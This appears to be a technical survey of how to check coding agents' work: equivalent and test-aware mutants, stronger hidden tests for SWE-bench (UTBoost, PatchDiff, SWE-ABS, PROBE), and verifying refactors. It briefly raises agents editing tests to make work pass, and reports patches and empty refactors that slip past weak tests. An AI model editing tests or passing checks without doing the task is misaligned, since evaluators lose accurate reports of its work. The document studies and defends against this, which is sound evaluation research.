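Little direct evidence exists on how closely planted defects match the ones agents make. For *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) planted 46 defects in three small services. Each was a single local edit that passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. They had also planned to collect faulty programs written by the agent, Claude Sonnet 5.5, but its final programs passed all the hidden tests in all 15 runs. They warn that their planted defects may not represent the ones agents make.

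### Mutants that no test can kill

Some edits don't create a defect. Suppose a tool changes `sorted(values)` to `sorted(values, reverse=True)` in the reference solution, sorting the list in descending order. The middle entry of an odd-length list stays where it is, and the two middle entries of an even-length list swap places, which doesn't change their average. The mutant still returns the right median for every list, so it is an equivalent mutant and no correct test can kill it.

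The same edit would matter in the original buggy function, which returns only one of the two middle entries. For 1, 2, 3, 4, the edit would change the result from 3 to 2. Whether a mutant is equivalent therefore depends on the rest of the program as well as the edit. *Lecture 2*, a set of university course notes, gives a simpler example. A function returns the smaller of two numbers, and the mutant compares them with `<=` instead of `<`. The comparisons give different results only when the numbers are equal, so both versions always return the same value.

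Equivalent mutants lower the mutation score unfairly. If 20 of 100 mutants are equivalent, a suite that kills every real defect scores 80%.

No general procedure can detect every mutant that behaves identically to the original code. If one existed, it could also determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Someone could write a function that runs the program and then returns 1, and a mutant that runs it and then returns 2. The two behave identically only if the program never finishes. Many individual cases are still easy to recognise.

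Estimates of the share of mutants that are equivalent vary widely. Foster and colleagues put the usual share at 10–15% for rule-based tools. Wang and colleagues treat it as negligible for model-written mutants, but when Foster and colleagues examined 381 of ACH's by hand, 137 (36%) were equivalent. In 93 of the 381, the model had only added a comment, such as one describing a nonexistent bug. The share is also high partly because ACH keeps only mutants that pass the existing tests. Equivalent mutants always pass, so their share rises as the tests kill others.

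Evaluators use several imperfect filters to remove equivalent mutants. The most reliable for finding real defects is to run the mutant and the original on many extra inputs. If any valid input gives different results, the mutant isn't equivalent. If all the results agree, the mutant may still differ on an input that wasn't tried. Sion and April treat mutants that pass both the visible and the hidden tests as probably equivalent and exclude them from the score. That saves work, but it also excludes any real defect that both sets of tests miss.

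A language model can judge the remaining cases. When ACH's judge called a mutant equivalent, it was right 79% of the time, but it found only 47% of the equivalent mutants. Discarding identical code and stripping added comments beforehand raised these figures to 95% and 96%. Most of the mutants were either obviously different or obviously the same, so Foster and colleagues don't credit the model with unusual skill. They also counted a mutant as different if it changed the program's internal state, even if the change never affected an output. A vote among several models may remove some errors, but the models can make the same mistakes. It is safer to ask each model for an input on which the two versions differ, and then run both versions on that input.

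Human review is practical if few mutants remain. Of the 381 that Foster and colleagues examined, only 10 needed noticeably more thought than the rest. A person can also remove mutants that differ from the original only in behavior the task statement doesn't specify. For example, if the statement doesn't say what a median function should do with an empty list, a mutant that returns 0 isn't equivalent to a reference solution that crashes, but no fair test could reject it.

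### Mutants written to evade the tests

Most mutants fail a test immediately, so they don't show where the test suite is weak. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) therefore use what they call test-aware mutation: they show the model the existing tests and ask for a subtle bug that passes them.

Their experiment uses EvalPlus, which adds much larger test suites to HumanEval and to MBPP, another set of short Python problems. For each of the 542 problems, the model received the task statement, a correct solution and the original tests, of which there were 7.7 on average for HumanEval and 3 for MBPP. It wrote one mutant without running any code. The researchers ran the original tests on the mutant and, if it passed, the larger suite. Each mutant had one of four outcomes:

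| Outcome | Original tests | Larger suite |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | The mutant doesn't compile or doesn't finish in time | Not run |
| Rejected | At least one test fails | Not run |
| Success | All tests pass | At least one test fails |
| Undetected | All tests pass | All tests pass |

A success is a real defect that the original tests miss. The best of the five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded far more often with the tests in its prompt than without them. Both prompts also did better than mutmut, which makes every mutant that its rules allow:

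| Method | Success rate on HumanEval | Success rate on MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with the tests | 87.8% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro without the tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| mutmut | 4.4% | 5.7% |

The second prompt told the model to get past tests it couldn't see, which helps explain the difference between the two prompts. Feedback made up for much of this disadvantage. When the model could retry up to twice after learning what had gone wrong, its success rate on HumanEval rose to 83.5% without the tests, compared with 98.2% with them.

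Mutmut produced 126 real defects, not far below Gemini's 144, but they were scattered among 2,841 mutants, a rate of 4.4%. The smaller model GPT 5.1 Codex Mini took 36.6 seconds per success on HumanEval, compared with 54.0 for mutmut, though that comparison leaves out the price of using the model. Results also depended heavily on the model, and GPT 4.1 Mini succeeded on only 31.7% of the HumanEval problems. The models' defects weren't clearly subtler than mutmut's, as measured by the share of the larger suite's tests that caught them.

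One of the researchers examined Gemini's 65 undetected mutants by hand. Only 9 were equivalent or differed only on inputs that the task excludes. Another 49 were real faults that even the larger suite had missed. For example, the suite for a problem that asks how often one string occurs in another never searches for an empty string. The other 7 depended on ambiguous problem statements, such as a request to merge three dictionaries that doesn't specify which value to keep when a key appears twice. Undetected mutants therefore can't be assumed to be equivalent, although that assumption is especially likely to fail for mutants written to evade tests.

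Test-aware mutants are good for finding gaps in a test suite but unsuitable for estimating how many defects it misses. The model picks mutants that should survive that suite, so a low mutation score is the intended result. To compare two suites fairly, the evaluator needs mutants made without access to either one.

### How many mutants, where, and at what cost

The right number of mutants depends on their purpose. ACH stops working on a class after finding one mutant that compiles and passes the existing tests, which is enough to prompt a new test. Li and colleagues try each operator 10 times per reference solution, because more attempts found few new survivors in early trials. They also request 10 mutants from a language model.

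Estimating a suite's score takes more mutants. If a suite misses one in ten of the defects that an injection method produces, it will still kill all of 10 independent mutants 35% of the time, but all of 30 only 4% of the time. Mutants are rarely independent, since one test often kills every mutant on the same line. Spreading them over different functions and requirements is therefore more informative than adding 20 more to one expression.

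For a bug fix, mutants naturally belong in the code that the fix changes. Li and colleagues mutate the whole function around each changed line, including nearby conditions that the fix relies on. Mutants elsewhere in the repository mostly measure how well the old tests cover old code. For an agent's new test suite, the evaluator can place mutants in the code the suite is meant to test, with more where a failure would do the most harm.

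A tool can easily remove duplicates if it compares the structure of the code, ignoring comments and spacing. Mutants can also be redundant without being identical. In the median function, `if False:` and `!= 1` mishandle odd-length lists in the same way, but `!= 1` also fails on even-length lists. Any test that kills the first mutant will therefore kill the second, so researchers say that the first subsumes the second. Dropping subsumed mutants matters because easy ones inflate the score. A suite that kills 90 trivial mutants and misses 10 difficult ones scores 90%, even though it may have caught nothing of interest.

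Running a 10-minute test suite on each of 300 mutants takes 50 hours. Running only the tests that execute the changed line usually saves the most time, since the others can't detect the change. The evaluator can also run the fastest tests first, spread the mutants over several machines, and stop testing each mutant after its first failure. But an evaluator who stops early won't know which other tests would have killed the mutant, and that information is needed to find redundant mutants.

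Every run also needs a time limit, because an edit to a loop can make it run forever. Kiele and colleagues count mutants that time out on the original tests as invalid, and Chang and colleagues discard them too. But a program that never finishes is defective, and a suite that hangs on it has in a sense detected the defect. An evaluator who wants to count these mutants as killed should first check that the unmodified program finishes well within the limit. Otherwise, timeouts caused by a slow machine would raise the score.

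## Using wrong fixes to find gaps in the hidden tests

A mutant that passes every hidden test is a wrong fix that the evaluator would have accepted from an agent. It also shows where the tests are weak, because the evaluator knows which behaviour the mutation changed. The evaluator can close the gap by adding a hidden test that the reference solution passes and the mutant fails, then look for another mutant that passes every test.

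Suppose the hidden tests for the median function check only the value it returns. The mutant that sorts the caller's own list then survives them, and this test kills it:

```python
def test_leaves_list_unchanged():
    values = [10, 1, 3, 2]
    median(values)
    assert values == [10, 1, 3, 2]
```

The reference solution sorts a copy and passes, but the mutant fails because it leaves the list as 1, 2, 3, 10. An agent's patch with the same fault would also fail.

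Four research projects from 2025 and 2026 looked for such gaps in SWE-bench Verified and checked patches that the benchmark had accepted. About 1% to 20% of those patches were wrong, depending on the project and who counted.

### Comparing agents' patches with the reference solution

The two projects from 2025 started from real patches instead of mutants. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests for each task, then ran them on the reference solution and on the agents' patches that had passed the original tests. If the results differed, two of the researchers examined the tests and patches by hand. One task was to change seaborn, a library for statistical charts, so that it could fit a curve to data with missing values. The original test covered only data with gaps in both x and y. A patch from an IBM agent passed that test but raised an error when only x had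 gaps, and the new test caught it.

UTBoost found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks. Agents on the December 2024 leaderboard had submitted 584 patches that passed the original tests for those tasks, but 92 of them (15.7%) failed the new tests. That rate applies only to the 26 tasks. UTBoost also found a bug in the program that reads the test logs. When a log entry ran over two lines, the program could mistake a line of description for the test's name and miss the real test. Fixing this bug exposed 79 wrong patches. Together with the new tests, the fix exposed 169.

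Wang and colleagues, who found the SymPy patch that allowed points with imaginary coordinates, examined all 877 accepted patches from three agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. When the researchers also ran the projects' other test files, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed a test that the reference solution passes. One Django patch, for example, encoded session data in a format that Django's existing decoder couldn't read. This check requires no new tests, so evaluators should run it before anything more elaborate.

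They then built a tool called PatchDiff, which prompts GPT-4o mini for tests that pass on one of two patches and fail on the other. To exclude flaky tests, PatchDiff runs each test 20 times on both patches and keeps it only if it passes every time on one and fails at least once on the other. It found such a test for 29.6% of the accepted patches.

That figure counts patches that behave differently from the reference solution, and such patches can still be correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of them by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because the task statement didn't specify the behaviour on which the patch and the reference differed. In one such task, matplotlib crashed when a user saved a figure in Python's own file format. The agent's patch stops the crash but discards the figure's link to the window that displays it. The developers'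 fix keeps that link available after loading, but the bug report doesn't specify which behaviour users need.

*Are Benchmark Tests Strong Enough?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) misreports 29.6% as the share of patches that are "behaviorally incorrect". Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of patches are wrong. Their estimate assumes that the 77 patches are typical of all 260 that PatchDiff flagged, which gives about 74 wrong patches, and adds 23 that failed the developers' tests but weren't flagged. On this estimate, the three agents' scores were 6.4 points too high on average (6.2 in the abstract). If all the undecided patches were also wrong, the share would be about 31%.

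### How SWE-ABS builds its tests

UTBoost can examine only tasks that some agent has solved, and it finds only the mistakes those agents made. Mutants of the reference solution avoid both limits. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as UTBoost, combines such mutants with tests aimed at unexecuted code.

Their opening example is a task about how Django starts a command-line session with a PostgreSQL database. The agent has to rewrite the code to pass the password in an environment variable, PGPASSWORD. Environment variables must be text, so the reference solution converts the password with `str(passwd)`, which means a password given as the number 123456 also works. The original test tries only the password "secret". Twenty-five accepted patches omit the conversion, and all of them fail a test that supplies a number.

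SWE-ABS starts from the task's issue description I, the reference solution P_gold and the original tests:

T_ori = T_base ∪ T_patch

T_base contains the project's existing tests, and T_patch contains the tests that the developers added with their fix. GPT-5 uses the description, the reference solution and T_patch to write a first set of new tests, T_initial, covering as many edge cases as it can.

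Next, the model tries to remove anything that ties these tests to the reference solution. It rewrites tests that contain exact error messages, a required order that the issue never mentions, or similar details. In one task from the astronomy library astropy, a generated test required an entire error message word for word. The rewritten test requires the words "expected", "found" and "first column" and the names of the two columns. This is looser, but a clear message that used "got" instead of "found" would still fail. The rewritten tests that the reference solution passes form the set T_td.

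SWE-ABS then uses program slicing to find the code that the fix affects. From each changed line, it traces forward to lines that use the values set there, and backward to lines that set the values used there. In the median function, a change to the line that sets `middle` would bring in the lines that use `middle` and the line that sets `ordered`. The relevant lines are

L_rel = (L_fwd ∪ L_bwd) ∩ L_executable

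where L_fwd and L_bwd are the results of the forward and backward traces. The tracing stays within the function or class that contains the change, since following every connection through a large project would cost too much. It can therefore miss effects on distant code.

A coverage tool records Cov(t), the relevant lines that each test t runs. The model receives the lines that no test has run and writes tests to reach them:

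T_cov = T_td ∪ LLM_cov(L_rel − ⋃ Cov(t))

The union covers every t in T_td, and LLM_cov stands for the tests the model writes for the lines it receives.

A test can run a line without checking what it does. The Django test with the password "secret" runs the line that sets PGPASSWORD, but passes whether or not that line converts the password to text. SWE-ABS therefore uses mutants, which are wrong fixes that still pass the developers' tests. The model is given the reference solution and those tests, and writes up to two mutants per task. In another astropy task, the library has to read a data format in which "NO", in any mix of upper and lower case, marks a missing value. The mutant accepts "NO" and "no", the only two forms in the tests, but fails on "No".

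Not every mutant is useful. One mutant for a matplotlib task was described as a subtle change to how the program draws grid lines, but its code differed from the reference solution only by a missing comment. SWE-ABS therefore uses language models to judge whether each mutant concerns the reported issue and whether it behaves exactly like the reference solution. It collects three judgments on each question and takes the majority answer. It then drops the irrelevant mutants and keeps the rest as P_rel. In a sample of 100 mutants, the automatic equivalence labels matched human labels 98% of the time.

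The mutants can now expose both errors that a test suite can make. Running T_cov on them gives two sets:

P_FN = {p ∈ P_rel : p is equivalent and fails T_cov}

P_FP = {p ∈ P_rel : p is not equivalent and passes T_cov}

FN and FP stand for false negative and false positive, the paper's terms for false rejection and false acceptance. A mutant in P_FN is a correct fix that some test rejects. The set T_fn contains all such tests, and the model loosens them to produce T'_fn. A mutant p in P_FP is a wrong fix that every test accepts, so the model writes new tests, T_mut(p), that the reference solution passes and p fails. The final suite is

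T_aug = (T_cov − T_fn) ∪ T'_fn ∪ ⋃ T_mut(p)

where the last union covers every p in P_FP. The whole process takes about 18.5 minutes and $2.50 per task.

### What the stronger tests rejected

Yu and colleagues collected 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents of December 2025, all of which had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%), including at least one patch in 251 of the 500 tasks. TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code fell from first place to fifth as its score dropped from 78.80% to 62.20%. Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview moved from second place to first with 65.40%.

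To find out which stage was responsible, they measured the results after each one:

| Tests added | Tasks in which an accepted patch fails | Average drop in agents' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Initial tests | 190 | 10.34 points |
| Initial and coverage tests | 198 | 11.30 points |
| Initial, coverage and mutant-based tests | 251 | 14.56 points |

Most of the effect came from giving a capable model the reference solution and asking it for more edge cases. Tests for unexecuted lines added only 8 tasks. Mutants added 53 according to the paper's table, but 44 according to its text. The table doesn't show how mutants would do on their own, because the earlier tests had already closed some of the gaps they would have found. Still, an evaluator with limited time could reasonably start with extra edge cases and then use mutants to find the remaining gaps.

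Two of the researchers classified the faults in 100 of the rejected patches. They attributed 47 to wrong logic, 35 to incomplete fixes, and most of the others to mishandled types or boundary cases. One logic error involved Django's "Save as new" button, which copies a record in the administration pages. Django showed the button to users with permission to change records, and the requested fix was to require permission to add them instead. An agent's patch required both permissions. The original tests didn't include a user who could add records but not change them.

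The method also found weak tests in SWE-Bench Pro, where at least one accepted patch failed in 97 of 150 sampled tasks (64.7%). This share isn't directly comparable to the 50.2% for SWE-bench Verified, because the Pro sample contained only tasks that some agent had solved. The 500 Verified tasks include some that no agent had solved, so those had no accepted patch to reject. The result still supports the conclusion that difficult tasks can have weak tests too.

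### Three conditions for admitting a test

Li and colleagues have a similar system that is stricter about which new tests it keeps. They called it STING in the first version of their paper and PROBE in the later one, *Probe to Generate*. PROBE makes mutants with rules and with GPT-5 mini, and in 385 of the 500 tasks (77%), at least one mutant passed all the original tests. GPT-5 mini produced 1,915 of these surviving mutants across 380 tasks, while the rules produced 209 across 50 tasks.

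They examined 77 of the affected tasks to see why mutants survived. In 43 tasks, the tests tried too few inputs. In 15, they skipped a path that the fix had changed, and in 13 they ran the right code but checked the result too loosely. For instance, Django splits long lists into pages, and one task requires a loop over the pages to yield page objects. The test turns each page into an ordinary list and compares the contents, so a mutant that returns ordinary lists passes. In the last 6 tasks, the tests started from an unrealistically clean environment. These include the PostgreSQL task, whose test never starts with PGPASSWORD already set.

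The model compares each surviving mutant with the reference solution and writes tests that should tell them apart. PROBE admits a test only if the reference solution passes it, at least one surviving mutant fails it, and it isn't tied to how the reference solution is written. To check the third condition, PROBE rewrites the reference solution in ways that preserve its behaviour, such as renaming variables or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, and discards any test that fails on a rewritten copy. A language model also screens out tests that seem specific to one implementation. The third condition cut the new tests from 1,316 in 236 tasks to 1,014 in 211.

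The Django change to `escape()` and `urlize()` shows how a mutant can lead to a test that catches a different mistake. The developers' test checks only the output of `escape()`, so a mutant of `urlize()` survived. PROBE used that mutant to write a test that sends text through both functions and checks the finished link. Trae's incomplete patch fails this test because it has a different fault in the same unchecked part of the program.

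Li and colleagues reran the accepted patches of ten leading agents against the new tests, which rejected 329 of them and lowered the agents' scores by 4.2 to 9.0 points. Repeating the process twice gave 353 and 312 rejections, so the total doesn't vary much from run to run.

In a sample of 66 rejected patches, 36 failed because the new tests used more revealing inputs. In one scikit-learn task, the code gave the same answer on the original inputs whether it rounded a number or cut off its decimals. Another 27 patches failed because the new tests followed the data through several functions, as the `urlize()` test does. The other 3 worked on a new object but failed on one the program had used before.

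### Why the estimates differ so much

The table gives the share of accepted patches that each method found to be wrong. The shares for UTBoost and PROBE are calculated from the published counts and scores.

| Method | Accepted patches checked | Share counted as wrong | What counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers' tests, run by Wang and colleagues | 877 from 3 agents | 7.8% | Failing an existing test that the reference solution passes |
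| PatchDiff and manual review | 877 from 3 agents | 11.0% (estimate) | A clear error found by a person |
| UTBoost, as counted in *SWE-ABS* | 11,041 from 30 agents | 1.0% | Failing a new test |
| UTBoost, as rerun by Li and colleagues | About 3,850 from 10 agents | 3.3% | Failing a new test |
| PROBE | About 3,850 from 10 agents | 8.5% | Failing a new test that met the three conditions |
| SWE-ABS | 11,041 from 30 agents | 19.8% | Failing a new test, after manual corrections |

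Different agents make different mistakes, so part of the variation comes from the choice of patches. This probably helps explain why UTBoost's results are much worse in later papers than in its own. *SWE-ABS* reports that UTBoost strengthened 10 tasks and rejected 105 patches, while *UTBoost* reports 26 strengthened tasks, and 92 rejected patches on those tasks alone. *SWE-ABS* counts a task as strengthened only if a patch from one of its 30 agents fails, and agents from 2025 may no longer make the mistakes that UTBoost caught in 2024. The paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy. It claims a 25-fold improvement over UTBoost by dividing 251 tasks by 10, but dividing by the 26 that *UTBoost* reports would give slightly less than 10.

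The choice of agents can't explain the difference between SWE-ABS and PROBE, however. Seven agents appear in both studies with the same original score. On average, these seven lose 14.8 points with the SWE-ABS tests and 7.3 with PROBE's. Four of them are shown here:

| Agent | Original score | Score with PROBE | Score with SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 72.4% | 62.2% |
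| Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.4% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| TRAE (June 2025) | 75.2% | 66.2% | 58.0% |

The tests themselves must account for nearly all of this difference. SWE-ABS used a larger model, and it keeps tests that the reference solution passes even if they kill no mutant. PROBE's conditions exclude many such tests, including some that would have caught real faults and some that would have rejected correct work. The model that writes the tests also matters. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with the open model GLM-4.7 on 50 tasks, the number of strengthened tasks stayed at 31, but the average drop shrank from 19.4 points to 15.9.

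The studies also use different standards for calling a patch wrong. Wang and colleagues left two thirds of their sample undecided. SWE-ABS and PROBE have no undecided category, because a patch either passes a test or fails it. A patch that handles an unspecified case differently from the reference solution counts as wrong if a test for that case gets through the filters. The SWE-ABS figure of 19.8% lies between the 11% of patches that Wang and colleagues estimate are clearly wrong and the 31% that they couldn't rule out.

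The methods also differ in which patches they reject. Li and colleagues reran UTBoost with GPT-5 mini, and it rejected 129 patches, only 14 of which were among the 329 that PROBE rejected. If each method had picked its patches at random from the roughly 3,850, about 11 would have overlapped. Li and colleagues conclude that the two methods find different faults, which is plausible because UTBoost uses agents' patches and PROBE uses mutants. But we would also expect such a small overlap if many of the rejections by one or both methods were mistaken. In *UTBoost*, people reviewed each disagreement, but Li and colleagues mention no such review for their rerun.

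PROBE's estimate of 8.5% and Wang and colleagues' estimate of 11.0% had the most careful checks on fairness. Both methods miss faults that their tests don't reach, so it seems reasonable to assume that at least one in ten accepted patches on this benchmark is wrong. The evidence for a rate as high as one in five is weaker.

### Whether the new tests encode the reference solution

The main objection to all these methods is that a new test may require something the developers happened to do but the task never asked for. In one task, the testing tool pytest crashed when it displayed test parameters that contained raw bytes. The reference solution displays them with a function that shortens long values, and sets the function's limit to 42 characters. SWE-ABS wrote a test that fails if the text is longer than that. A fix that used the same function with its default limit of 240 would stop the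 crash but fail the test.

When Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks, they found tests of this kind in 53 (10.6%), despite an earlier step meant to remove them. They corrected those tests before calculating their main results. If the 53 tasks are left out, 1,683 patches are still rejected (15.2% of those accepted), down from 2,184, and 206 tasks are still strengthened, down from 251.

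The 10.6%, which the paper calls a false-negative rate, is the share of tasks with a faulty test. It doesn't measure how many correct patches the tests rejected, and its denominator includes tasks where the new tests rejected nothing. Before the corrections, at most 259 tasks had new tests that rejected a patch (the 206 and up to 53 more), so as many as one in five of those tasks may have had a test tied to the reference solution.

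Some of the remaining tests are debatable too. The PostgreSQL task, as *SWE-ABS* summarises it, doesn't mention passwords that aren't text. A careful developer might convert the password anyway, but another might fairly assume that passwords are always strings. If the test is unfair, 25 of the rejections are wrongful. Several agents often make the same choice, so a few unfair tests can cause many wrongful rejections. The classification of 100 rejected patches doesn't show how many were wrongly rejected, because it has no category for correct patches.

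The automatic safeguards are weakest against this kind of error. PROBE's rewritten copies behave exactly like the reference solution, so a copy of the pytest fix would still shorten its output to 42 characters and pass the unfair test. The equivalence vote in SWE-ABS has a similar weakness. A correct fix with a limit of 240 characters doesn't behave exactly like the reference solution, so the vote would label it a wrong fix, and the system would then write a test to reject it. The relevance vote offers some protection because the models are instructed to discard a mutant that changes a value the issue never specified.

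Manual checks give some reassurance about PROBE. Two of the researchers examined the 66 sampled rejections and report that all the patches were wrong, although elsewhere the paper mentions one ambiguous case. But these reviewers had helped build the system, and they knew its tests had rejected every patch they examined. A fairer check would give a mix of accepted and rejected patches to reviewers who don't know which are which.

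Before writing a test for a surviving mutant, an evaluator should compare the mutant with the task statement and drop it if the statement doesn't rule out its behaviour. Independently written correct patches are a better check on the new tests than rewritten copies of the reference solution, because they can differ from it in behaviour as well as in code.

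## Judging a refactor

A bug fix starts from behaviour that is wrong, but a refactor starts from code that already works. Suppose an online shop checks quantities in two places. The file `orders.py` contains this function, and `returns.py` contains an identical copy:

```python
def check_quantity(text):
    quantity = int(text)
    if quantity < 1:
        raise ValueError("quantity must be at least 1")
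    return quantity
```

`place_order` uses the first copy of `check_quantity`, and `request_return` uses the second. The agent's task is to move `check_quantity` into a new file, `validation.py`, make both callers use it, delete the old copies and change nothing else.

An empty patch passes every test of what the shop does, however many there are, because the old code supplies the right answers. Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Refactor Bench*, call this problem "blindness". Their 20 tasks move a whole project to another language, framework, platform or build system, which is a bigger job than most refactors but follows the same logic. They write R_A for the original repository, R_S for the agent's version and O(R) for everything an outside user can observe about the program built from R. The agent has preserved behaviour if

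O(R_S) = O(R_A)

An untouched repository meets this condition automatically, so a second condition requires that the new technology builds the program and that the old one is gone.

Agents can complete a refactor without preserving behaviour, and vice versa. Hong and colleagues found that 340 of 520 runs completed the migration, but 252 of those broke some tested behaviour. Another 30 runs passed every behaviour test without doing the migration, about a quarter of the 118 runs that would have been accepted on tests alone.

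### Recording what the old code does

The evaluator can get the expected results for a refactor by running the old code. For the shop, the evaluator calls `place_order` and `request_return` on a range of inputs and saves each result. Both accept "3" and raise an error for "0" and "2.5". They also accept " 4 ", because Python ignores the spaces around a number. Perhaps nobody intended that, but the agent was told to change nothing else, so the evaluator doesn't have to decide whether it is right.

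The tests should call functions that the refactor will keep. A test that calls `orders.check_quantity` could fail on a correct patch, because the task asks the agent to delete that copy.

Tools can write such tests automatically. *RefAgent* (Oueslati, Lamothe and Khomh, 2025) describes a system of cooperating agents that refactors Java programs. Before any refactoring, the system runs a test generator called EvoSuite on the original program, then uses the generated tests alongside the developers' own. It reports failures to the model for up to 20 rounds of repair, so these are visible tests. An evaluator can use the same method but keep the generated tests hidden.

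Before relying on the recorded tests, the evaluator plants defects in the code the refactor will move. Suppose the shop's existing tests call both functions with "3" but only `place_order` with "0". Changing `quantity < 1` to `quantity < 0` in `orders.py` makes a test fail. The same change in `returns.py` doesn't, so the tests would still pass if the refactor let customers return zero items. The evaluator should therefore plant each defect in every copy of the code, especially when the copies differ, because merging them then changes what at least one caller does.

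A second defect replaces `int(text)` with `int(float(text))`, which turns "2.5" into 2 instead of raising an error. The existing tests in both files still pass with this defect, but a recorded test with "2.5" fails.

Hong and colleagues recorded 130,118 checks this way and rejected any migration that failed even one. Of the 340 completed migrations, 58% passed at least 99% of the checks, but only 26% passed them all. They argue that a library that gives a wrong answer once in a thousand calls can't replace the old one, since some other program may depend on that answer. The rule is sensible for a refactor, but the evaluator first has to remove unstable results, such as any that contain the time of day, or the rule will reject correct work.

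### Comparing old and new code on the same inputs

Recorded tests cover only the inputs that someone chose or a tool saved. The evaluator can also run the original and refactored code on thousands of generated inputs and look for differences, a method called differential fuzzing. The comparison has to cover errors as well as results. *FrontierRefactor* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of refactors meant to make code faster, compares return values, exceptions, printed output and exit codes. It allows a tiny difference between decimal results where the order of arithmetic may change.

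Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, used this method to measure how much ordinary tests miss. They asked six language models to simplify or speed up small Python programs from HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, a third set of programming problems. They ran the old and new versions on 1,000 inputs for each full program and 2,000 for each single function. The inputs had to follow each program's rules for valid input, since a difference on an invalid input would prove nothing.

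Depending on the model, between 19% and 35% of the refactorings changed the program's behaviour. The existing tests missed 202 of the 933 faulty refactorings, or about 22%. Assuming every harmless refactoring passed the tests, about 7% of those that passed were faulty. Having more tests didn't help much. APPS has about 21 tests per problem, and they missed 22.4% of the faulty refactorings, while MBPP has three per problem, and they missed 21.7%.

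The models were GPT-4o and five open models, so current agents may well do better on programs this small. But the models were prompted to return the original code if they couldn't safely improve it, and unchanged code counts as equivalent, so the error rate among programs the models changed could be higher.

As with suspected equivalent mutants, a single difference on a valid input proves that the two versions behave differently, but agreement on every input tried doesn't prove that they are equivalent. Suppose the evaluator draws 2,000 inputs at random. If the new version is wrong on one input in 1,000, the comparison misses the fault about 14% of the time (0.999²⁰⁰⁰), and if it is wrong on one in 10,000, about 82% of the time. These figures also assume that the generator can produce the inputs that expose the fault, and a generator that writes only whole numbers will never produce "2.5".

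A coding agent can search for differences more purposefully. After a migration has passed all the recorded checks, Hong and colleagues give six agents both versions of the code and an hour each. Five each examine an assigned part of the program, and the sixth may look anywhere. An agent's claim counts only if it submits a test that passes on the original and fails on the new version, and the result must repeat three times. The agents found such a test for 60 of the 88 migrations that had passed everything else, even though the tasks averaged more than 6,000 recorded checks each. Moving a program from C to Rust creates many more chances for hidden differences than merging two functions, so the rate for ordinary refactors is probably lower. The evaluator still has to judge whether anyone would care about a difference, because a test can't show that.

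### Checking the structure

The evaluator should specify the new interface in the task statement, in this case the file `validation.py` and the function `check_quantity`. A hidden test can then import the function from its new location, and that import fails on an empty patch. If the statement leaves out a name that the test needs, the test is too narrow. In *SWE Atlas*, 64% of the refactoring tasks specify an interface.

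The amount of detail in the instructions changes what a refactoring task measures. *CodeTaste* (2026) scores agents on whether they preserve behaviour and how closely their patch matches a human refactoring. Agents scored up to 70% when the instructions described the refactoring in detail, but less than 8% when they had to work out what needed changing. A low score without detailed instructions is hard to interpret, because the agent may have made a different but equally useful improvement.

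An interface test can't show that the old code is gone. The agent could add `validation.py` and leave both copies in place, with the callers still using them. A search for `def check_quantity` should find exactly one definition, but it would miss a renamed copy. To catch that, the evaluator can replace the body of the shared function with a stub and rerun the tests for both callers. If the tests for `request_return` still pass, `request_return` is using some other code. Ma and colleagues exposed an unused library in the same way.

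The evaluator must also confirm that the agent hasn't edited any tests. Some existing tests may need new names or import paths after a refactor, which gives an agent a plausible reason to change them. The *SWE Atlas* instructions remove that reason by telling the agent that the test files are already updated and that it must not change them.

The table shows the results of the checks on four patches for the shop. One does nothing, one adds the shared function but leaves the old code unchanged, one moves the function but switches to `int(float(text))`, and one is correct.

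| Check | Does nothing | Keeps the copies | Changes an error case | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's existing tests | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Recorded tests, including "2.5" | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Comparison on generated inputs | Passes | Passes | Fails if the inputs include decimals | Passes |
| Hidden test of `validation.check_quantity("3")` | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
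| Search for old definitions | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |

### Refactors that pass the tests but are unfinished

Each of the 70 refactoring tasks in *SWE Atlas* has about 18 tests and 17 checklist items, which the paper calls rubrics. The items, which a model grades yes or no, fall into four categories:

| Category | What the items check | Counts towards the score |
|---|---|---|
| Code maintainability | The agent made the requested changes of structure | Yes |
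| Artifact cleanup | Old definitions, helpers and unused imports are gone | Yes |
| Negative rubrics | The agent introduced no faults such as broken interfaces | Yes |
| Documentation maintainability | Comments and documentation match the new code | No |

One task concerns k6, a tool for testing how websites cope with heavy traffic. The agent must move the code that collects data about web requests into its own package and raise a connection timeout to ten seconds. The tests check the new package. The checklist also covers what the tests don't, such as whether the old `tracingEnabled` method is gone and the timeout has changed.

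If the benchmark used only tests, every model would pass 60–80% of the tasks when run in mini-SWE-agent, a simpler agent program than Claude Code. Pass rates for the required checklist items were roughly 15 to 40 points lower. The best full score, which requires passing both, was 38.60% with mini-SWE-agent. The best with any agent program was 48.57%, by Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code.

The strongest models differed most clearly from the open-weight ones (models anyone can download and run) in code maintainability and artifact cleanup. Even the strongest often left the restructuring unfinished. Another k6 task asks the agent to replace two methods, `SetMain` and `RunMain`, with one that runs a script and reuses the saved result if called again. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new method but kept both old ones. The new method also reran the script on every call, so a hidden test that called it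 twice failed in all three attempts.

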